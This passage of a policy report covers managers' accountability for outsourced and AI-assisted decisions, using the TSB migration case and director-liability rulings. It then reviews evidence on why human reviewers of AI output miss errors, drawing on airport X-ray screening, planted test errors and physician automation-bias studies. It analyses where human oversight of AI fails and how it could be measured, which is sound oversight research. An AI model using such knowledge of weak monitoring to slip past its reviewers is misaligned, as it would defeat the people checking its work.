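The case of Carlos Abarca shows how the regulators apply a "reasonable steps" test to a manager who relied on a supplier. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB was still using the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, and planned to move to a new platform. SABIS, the IT subsidiary of TSB's new Spanish owner, Sabadell, was to build and run the platform with 85 subcontractors. Abarca's statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the move, and he answered for the bank's relationship with SABIS. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB.

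The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out what happened in April 2018:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4–5 April | SABIS asks its four most critical subcontractors to confirm that they are ready, and three do |
| 5 April | SABIS writes to Abarca that it is confident, although some tests remain |
| 10 April | The fourth subcontractor confirms. TSB's board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds |
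| 17 April | The remaining tests finish. Abarca attests that SABIS is prepared |
| 18 April | The board considers a 972-page memo recommending the move |
| 20–22 April | TSB moves to the new platform |

The customers' data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch banking failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took almost eight months to resolve it fully. Going back to the old system was practically impossible.

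Abarca's assurance about SABIS took up one paragraph of the memo. He wrote that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready, and added: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board papers did not include SABIS's letter. The PRA found that the letter and the subcontractors' confirmations were partly statements of "good intention or expectations", and that all but one came with outstanding tasks or tests. It faulted Abarca for not finding out:

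- whether the preparations were complete
- whether SABIS had critically assessed its subcontractors' assurances or just accepted them
- what earlier faults in payments, the mobile app and cash machines implied about SABIS's ability to run everything else

He also did not ask SABIS for an updated letter before the board decided.

The PRA set Abarca's penalty at 15 per cent of his annual income of £777,357, or £116,600, then reduced it to £81,620, about 38 days' pay, because he settled. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines to the two regulators, according to the Bank of England. The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless. It punished him under a conduct rule for senior managers, which has its own "reasonable steps" test, and did not use the duty of responsibility. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

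Abarca was not an accountability placeholder, because he had the expertise and authority to question SABIS, and nearly two weeks after the letter to do it. He had also been instrumental in postponing the move in 2017, so he was able to stop it. But many people relied on his signature. The board trusted Abarca, who trusted SABIS, which trusted its subcontractors, much as the lawyers at Butler Snow each assumed that someone else had checked the citations. Consultants had written more than 40 reports on the project, but these did not make up for the failure to question SABIS.

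### Relying on an AI supplier

The PRA wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and its reasoning applies easily to AI. Suppose a lender buys a tool for assessing loans, and the supplier writes that the tool is 98 per cent accurate and that the company behind the underlying AI model has confirmed it is safe. A manager who learns from Abarca's case would ask whose loans the supplier tested it on, which tests are unfinished, and whether the supplier checked the model company's claims or passed them on unchecked.

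A manager also needs to know what happens when the model changes. Tom Mutton, a Bank of England director, told MPs that understanding when a model has changed is one of the most difficult parts of controlling it (Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025)). If the model company releases a new version in May, the supplier's letter from April may be of little use. Non-binding draft guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, suggests that buyers ask how much human oversight a supplier provides when it deploys updates (*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026)).

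Abarca could at least demand answers from a sister company, but a small lender has much less influence over an AI company with thousands of customers. The lender's manager might have to test the tool on the firm's own past cases, limit it to small loans or decide not to buy it.

### Directors who do not look

Courts had rejected ignorance as an excuse long before the regime. In Francis v. United Jersey Bank (1981), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the case of Lillian Pritchard, a director of a family firm that arranged insurance for insurers. Her sons took millions of dollars from clients' funds and recorded the money as loans. She had visited the office once and never read the annual accounts, which were only a few pages long and would have revealed what her sons were doing.

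The court upheld a judgment of more than $10 million against Pritchard's estate, writing that a director cannot hide behind "a paper shield bearing the motto, 'dummy director'". It required a nominal director to do the job or leave the post. Pritchard had the legal right to see the accounts and the standing to object, though the result may seem harsh because she was elderly and had been ill and grieving for her husband.

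Re Barings (No 5), a 1999 English case, concerned directors who delegated too trustingly. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had hidden losses that destroyed Barings bank in 1995, which was easier because he also controlled the office that recorded his trades. Managers in London sent hundreds of millions of pounds to Singapore without establishing what the money was for. The judge disqualified three former directors from running companies. He held that directors may delegate work but must keep supervising it, and must know enough about the business to do so.

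American food and drug law goes further, because an executive can commit a crime without knowing about the violation. In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's manager over mislabelled and substandard medicines, although he had no personal part in the shipments. In United States v. Park (1975), the Court explained the limits of this "responsible corporate officer" doctrine.

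John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff and learned that a vice-president was dealing with the problem, but a second inspection found rodents again. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that prosecutors must show that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to do so has a defence.

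Like Abarca, Park had evidence of earlier trouble and accepted an assurance that someone else was handling it. The test of power also helps separate responsible managers from placeholders.

### Has the regime changed behaviour?

In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the regime, a large majority of the firms surveyed thought it had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the firms were answering their own regulator.

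Published penalties against senior managers have been rare. In the best-known early case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The small number of cases could mean that managers are careful or that regulators seldom catch those who aren't. In the incentive model, a manager who doesn't expect to be caught has less reason to check decisions, although a public disaster like TSB's is much easier to trace to one person than a wrongly refused loan.

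The staggered start allows a better test. Banks joined in 2016 and most other firms in 2019, so researchers could compare how often the two groups broke similar rules in the years between. They would have to allow for other changes, such as the many new rules banks faced after the crisis.

In July 2025, the government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping the principle of individual responsibility. At the Treasury Committee's hearing that October, David Geale of the FCA said the regime made firms cautious about AI because "somebody is on the hook". He knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management structure for AI was inadequate, but he said the FCA had acted against a high-cost lender that did not adequately understand its own algorithm.

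### The debate over AI

MPs at that hearing doubted that executives understood their AI systems. The witnesses cited a survey in which 46 per cent of firms only partly understood the AI they used. One MP, Chris Coghlan, said the discussion gave him déjà vu, because in 2007 he had audited mortgage-based investments for an investment bank and "didn't have a clue" what was in the models.

Geale told the MPs that "I did not understand it" is not a defence. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that how well a bank must understand an AI depends on the risk, so it needs to know far more about one that trades than about one that helps with research. This standard is sensible, but a manager can apply it only after working out how much harm the system could do.

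The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) called for guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about AI. The committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Senior managers liable under UK regulatory regime decisions made AI*. The FCA's response in April relied on the existing regime and a 2024 explanation of its rules (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026)).

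Jakubowski reports in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (2026) that financial firms had meanwhile been telling the Bank of England that keeping a human in the loop was becoming harder as they used more AI. Alexander reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) that in May, officials from the Bank and the FSB also questioned that safeguard and suggested that overall accountability matters more. Mutton had similarly told the MPs that supervisors cannot check every position in a trading book but can check the framework around it.

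The FSB's June draft keeps human review and defines meaningful oversight as people having enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The mention of incentive is valuable because neither the EU's AI Act nor Colorado's rules explicitly require that reviewers have a reason to check. The FSB suggests judging staff partly on the quality of their oversight and investigating cases where reviewers always approve an AI agent's recommendations.

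In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought they revealed little about what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In November, the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)). That makes clear who is accountable for the agent, but managers also need to know which precautions would count as reasonable.

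### A placeholder at a higher level?

A sceptic could object that the regime only moves the problem from junior staff to senior managers. A manager who answers for a million automated loan decisions a year cannot review them any better than a clerk could.

But the manager makes different decisions, such as whether to use the system, how many reviewers to employ and when to switch it off, and these are few enough to make carefully. The manager could have specialists recheck a random sample of 1,000 applications, which would take about 330 hours at 20 minutes each. If they found 20 errors, the true error rate would probably be between 1 and 3 per cent. A later sample with 50 errors would be a clear warning.

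Sampling can miss problems that affect few people. If a minority group makes up 1 per cent of applicants, the sample would contain only about ten of its members, so the specialists should examine extra files from that group. Sampling also cannot prevent a sudden disaster. To guard against one, the manager needs limits on what the system can do and a tested way to stop it.

The objection is much stronger when the named manager lacks power over the system. Addleshaw Goddard notes that many people can be involved in a firm's use of AI, and that responsibility often falls to the chief of operations. Suppose the head of lending chooses the tool, sets the number of reviewers and earns a bonus for growth. The chief of operations is then an accountability placeholder, despite their seniority, if they cannot delay the launch or get money for audits.

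The "reasonable steps" test gives some protection to a senior manager who does not really oversee the AI-assisted decisions they are accountable for, because a regulator must consider what someone in that position could have done. But the manager may have to argue that they had little control over an area that their statement of responsibilities assigned to them. The firm remains liable even if the manager is not.

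Regulators could look for this problem before anything goes wrong by asking each manager for an example of when they delayed or restricted an AI system, and how they checked what the supplier told them. The second question is needed because Abarca could have cited the 2017 postponement in answer to the first, yet he accepted SABIS's letter too readily the following April.

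## What keeps reviewers attentive: airport screening and medical trials

A senior manager who answers for an AI system needs to know whether the people reviewing its output would notice a mistake. Airports have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A security officer who examines X-ray images of passengers' bags may never see a real bomb, but has to recognise one if it appears.

### Why people miss rare things

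In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in simulated X-rays of bags. The searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

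According to Wolfe, when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays about the same, so the effect can occur even in skilled, alert people.

Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. They had missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal work, as many as 30 per cent according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

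People also adjust to how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

A reviewer checking an AI that errs once in 200 cases is also looking for a rare target. In the incentive model earlier in this report, the chance that a check catches an error was fixed. If the prevalence effect applies to reviewing AI decisions, that chance falls as the AI improves, even when the reviewer tries just as hard.

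### Fictional weapons in real bags

Many airports use threat image projection (TIP) to show screeners threats more often than they would otherwise see them. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the actual bag.

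The system also records each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional threats they catch. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

There is some evidence that TIP helps screeners find threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted it, compared with those that had not. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and American performance data are secret.

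Becker and colleagues ran cleaner tests in the laboratory. In one, 81 people searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. Planting extra targets raised the share of real ones they found from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent, with almost no false alarms. But one letter made up 80 per cent of the planted targets, and most of the gain came from that letter:

| Real target | Found without planted targets | Found with planted targets |
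|---|---|---|
| The letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| The letter planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% (could be chance) |

Eye tracking in another of the experiments suggested that this happened because people had learned to look at shapes resembling the letter they saw planted most often. An airport that planted mostly guns might therefore do little to help its screeners find explosives, although guns and explosives may have more in common than the letters T and O.

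Having two people screen each image is an alternative to planting targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over using two readers. However, a second reader costs more.

Threat image projection (TIP) is better established as a way to measure attention. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' hit rates predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. An earlier study had found such a link in only one of two data sets.

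A hit rate based on a few images is mostly luck, because some fictional threats are much easier to spot than others. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. When a score has consequences for someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r:

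> k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Raising the test's reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 would require a test 3.9 times as long, with nearly 400 fictional threats. At this airport, 2.9 per cent of bags contained a fictional threat, so a screener would have to examine more than 13,000 bags to see that many.

Some of the images are also unconvincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. About a third of TIP images looked wrong or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to spot bad editing instead of bombs, but the damage seems small so far. Based on a later experiment, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimated that removing badly aligned threats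 would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

Someone also has to collect the results. The US government's audit office found that airports had not been sending all their TIP results to the national database as required (GAO, 2016). They have since fixed this.

### Planting errors for people who review AI

A lender could test its loan reviewers in much the same way. It would take old applications that specialists had already decided, attach a wrong AI recommendation to each, and mix them into the normal queue. If a reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation, the software would withdraw the file before any letter was sent and show the reviewer what they had missed. The lender would also need to plant files with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

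*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends this test to any executive who relies on human oversight, along with limits beyond which the AI must leave the decision to a person. Because the lender would know which recommendations were wrong, the test would show whether reviewers catch them, which override rates cannot show.

Testing one reviewer with a reasonable workload takes months. Someone who reviews 48 files a day, with errors planted in 2 per cent of them, sees about one planted error a day and would take around five months to see 100. A team of 20 would together see 100 in just over a week. A lender could therefore find out fairly quickly whether its review works, but should be slow to punish an individual for a low score.

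Planted errors are most useful if they resemble the AI's real ones, but a company knows only about the errors it has found. It could add new examples from appeals and audits. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its fictional threats every year. If an AI system changes every few months, its planted errors would probably need to be replaced faster.

The evidence that planting test items improves detection comes from visual searches, which differ a lot from reading a loan file. Anthropic planted a dangerous command to measure whether its testers were paying attention, but did not test whether planting such items regularly would make them more attentive.

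Kunar and colleagues tested the effect of exaggerating how many errors reviewers miss, using people without medical training who searched mammograms for cancer. Those who were told they were missing about 40 per cent of the cancers, twice the supposed average, missed fewer but raised more false alarms, because they had become more suspicious rather than better at recognising cancer.

### Doctors and a failing AI

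In a German experiment, 48 physicians classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that got worse as they used it (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but set it to be right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that something was wrong.

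The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored zero, so the physicians rejected many of its wrong answers. But after the first block they did worse with the AI than physicians did on the same recordings without it.

Only 12.5 per cent mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

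A small decline in an AI's accuracy is hard to notice over ten cases. Suppose a physician working alone is right 75 per cent of the time. They will disagree with an AI that is 90 per cent accurate in about three cases out of ten, and with one that is 60 per cent accurate in four or five. The physician could easily attribute the extra disagreement to chance or a difficult patient. An AI that is always wrong should be easier to notice, because the physician would disagree with it in seven or eight cases out of ten.

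The sample included 18 final-year medical students, and most participants were not heart specialists. The physicians had only the recording and a few basic facts about the patient. A real AI's performance would also rarely drop so fast. Experience made no detectable difference, but only 11 participants were experienced physicians.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience did help. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

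| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still followed it in many cases. A hospital cannot solve the problem just by having a senior doctor do the review.

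### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Half of the physicians in the heart-sound study had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds; the other half saw the AI's answer first. Researchers call the first approach cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but the two groups did about equally well overall. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

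The first group's initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, even though the sounds and pictures no longer matched. Their final answers got worse because the physicians abandoned correct judgments when the AI contradicted them. They also became less confident in their initial answers as the experiment went on. Apparently, some physicians took the growing disagreement as a sign that they were the ones making mistakes.

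In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing could reduce overreliance on AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

The kind of advice may account for part of the difference. A fluent explanation can shape how a doctor reads the evidence, so it makes sense to hide it until the doctor has examined the evidence. The heart-sound AI gave only a one-word verdict, which contained less that could mislead the physicians. The claim that the AI was 96 per cent accurate may also have made them too ready to defer to it afterwards. But nobody has compared these possible causes directly, and with 24 people in each group, the reversal in the last block could be partly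 chance.

Judging first is also useful even if reviewers later defer to the AI, because it leaves a record of what each of them thought before the AI could influence them. If a hospital had pooled the initial answers of those 24 physicians, it would have had 240 for each block. Assuming the physicians were right 75 per cent of the time, their disagreements with the AI would have risen from about 72 cases in the first block to 180 in the last. The hospital could then have switched the AI off, even if no single physician had realised that it was failing.

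### Paying people to think for themselves

Employers could also pay reviewers to do more than accept the AI's answer. Holstein and colleagues used their accept-or-solve model to derive a bonus for this and tested it on 180 people online. Each person had five minutes to classify up to 30 blurred images. They could see the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose whether to accept the answer or classify the image themselves.

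The researchers paid one group 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group got 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence for each one they solved themselves. A third group also got 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence for solving images on which the AI had low confidence. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
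|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses changed behaviour a great deal, but the flat one slightly reduced accuracy. Many people who received it chose to solve the problem and then entered the AI's answer anyway. Some may have agreed with the AI, but participants also admitted doing this for the money.

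The targeted bonus worked much better on the images where people had something to add. Overall, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point. People also found the work more demanding and completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. An employer would gain from the bonus only if a wrong answer did much more harm than a delay.

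The targeted bonus also requires an AI that accurately estimates when it is likely to be wrong. A failing AI may report high confidence in its mistakes, and the bonus would then steer people away from the cases that most need their attention.

### Time, workload and the reject button

A minimum review time may not make doctors who sign denials in seconds review them more carefully. Researchers tested a similar measure in visual searches by making people wait before they could answer, and it did not remove the prevalence effect. People can spend the extra seconds without searching any harder. Becker and colleagues note that even showing people which parts of the image they had not looked at made no difference. A minimum time does remove the reward for rushing, so it may still be worth having where the current pace makes reading impossible.

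Signing a promise to do one's best did not reliably help either. In experiments by Kunar and colleagues, it reduced misses when people searched for letters, but not when they searched mammograms for cancer. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers. If these results apply to reviewers, reminding them how a decision affects the person it is about will do more to make them careful than having them sign a form.

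Random audits have a better record of finding poor work. Covert tests at American airports exposed deficiencies in screeners' performance in 2017, according to GAO (2019). But officials had found deficiencies in the covert testing process itself two years earlier, so the auditors need checking too. How much audits improve attention between tests is less clear, and probably depends on how often they happen and whether reviewers hear the results.

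Most of the other advice is sensible but has less direct evidence behind it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers who have only seconds for each case clearly need a workload limit, but the right limit is harder to find. Airport screeners usually switch tasks after about 20 minutes. Attention fell during long sessions in Anthropic's test of coding agents, but Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that this decline may not occur in real breast screening. An employer could find out whether its own reviewers' attention declines by planting errors at different times of day.

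Making outputs as easy to reject as to accept would correct the imbalance in systems like the Home Office's, which asked officials to explain their decisions only when they disagreed. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that people justify important decisions in their own words. Removing a penalty for disagreement is fair to reviewers but does not help them judge when to disagree. The flat bonus is a partial test of equal treatment, because the researchers set it so that always accepting the AI's answer and always solving the problem oneself would pay about the same. Reliance fell sharply, but accuracy did not improve.

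Reviewers also need the authority to stop a system that has gone wrong. But this authority would have been little use to most of the physicians in the heart-sound study, who did not realise that the AI was failing. It would be more useful to someone who could see results from the whole hospital, along with a rule that automatically stops the system when planted errors or audits reveal too many failures.

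### When the AI does better alone

All of these measures assume that a more engaged reviewer makes better decisions. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because it found that adding a person tended to help only when the person was better at the task than the AI. Most of the studies it covered predate today's systems, and AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

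Recent medical studies show the same problem. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI was 90 per cent accurate, but the physicians using it were only 81 per cent accurate. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI identified every severe case of a narrowed heart valve. Cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of them. Their reporting changed little after they saw the AI's advice, and the most experienced were particularly unlikely to change. Doctors can evidently rely too little on an accurate AI as well as too much on an inaccurate one.

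Yet doctors and AI can also work well together. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle collapsed lungs when an AI assisted them. So a hospital cannot tell from the general literature whether its own doctors will improve or worsen an AI's results.

The review also needs a defined goal. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards: the doctor and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. In their study, physicians using the AI did no better than the AI alone while it was working well, and did worse than physicians alone once it was not.

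Even so, the physicians protected patients from the worst failure. Their decisions were about 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the AI's when it was 90 per cent accurate, but 58 points more accurate when it was always wrong. If an AI were always in one of those two states, having physicians make every decision would raise average accuracy only if the AI were in the second state for more than about 13 per cent of cases. Few hospitals would keep using a system that broke down so often. It would be better to let the AI decide and have specialists recheck a random sample. In 30 rechecked cases, they would expect to find about three errors if the AI were working and 30 if it were broken.

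This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but missing a serious heart condition is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A hospital could let doctors add a referral but not cancel one the AI recommended. The doctors could then catch some of the cases the AI missed without causing any new misses, though more healthy patients would be scanned. This check may still catch very little, as Anthropic's test of auto mode suggested.

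When a trial shows that a routine review adds nothing, the organisation should remove it and use the reviewers' time for appeals, audits and cases that are difficult for the AI. The people who used to catch the AI's errors will then get out of practice, which is a problem if the AI changes or starts to receive unusual cases. So the organisation needs to repeat the trial after major updates and keep some people doing the work without AI. It should also take responsibility for individual decisions itself instead of asking anyone to sign for them.
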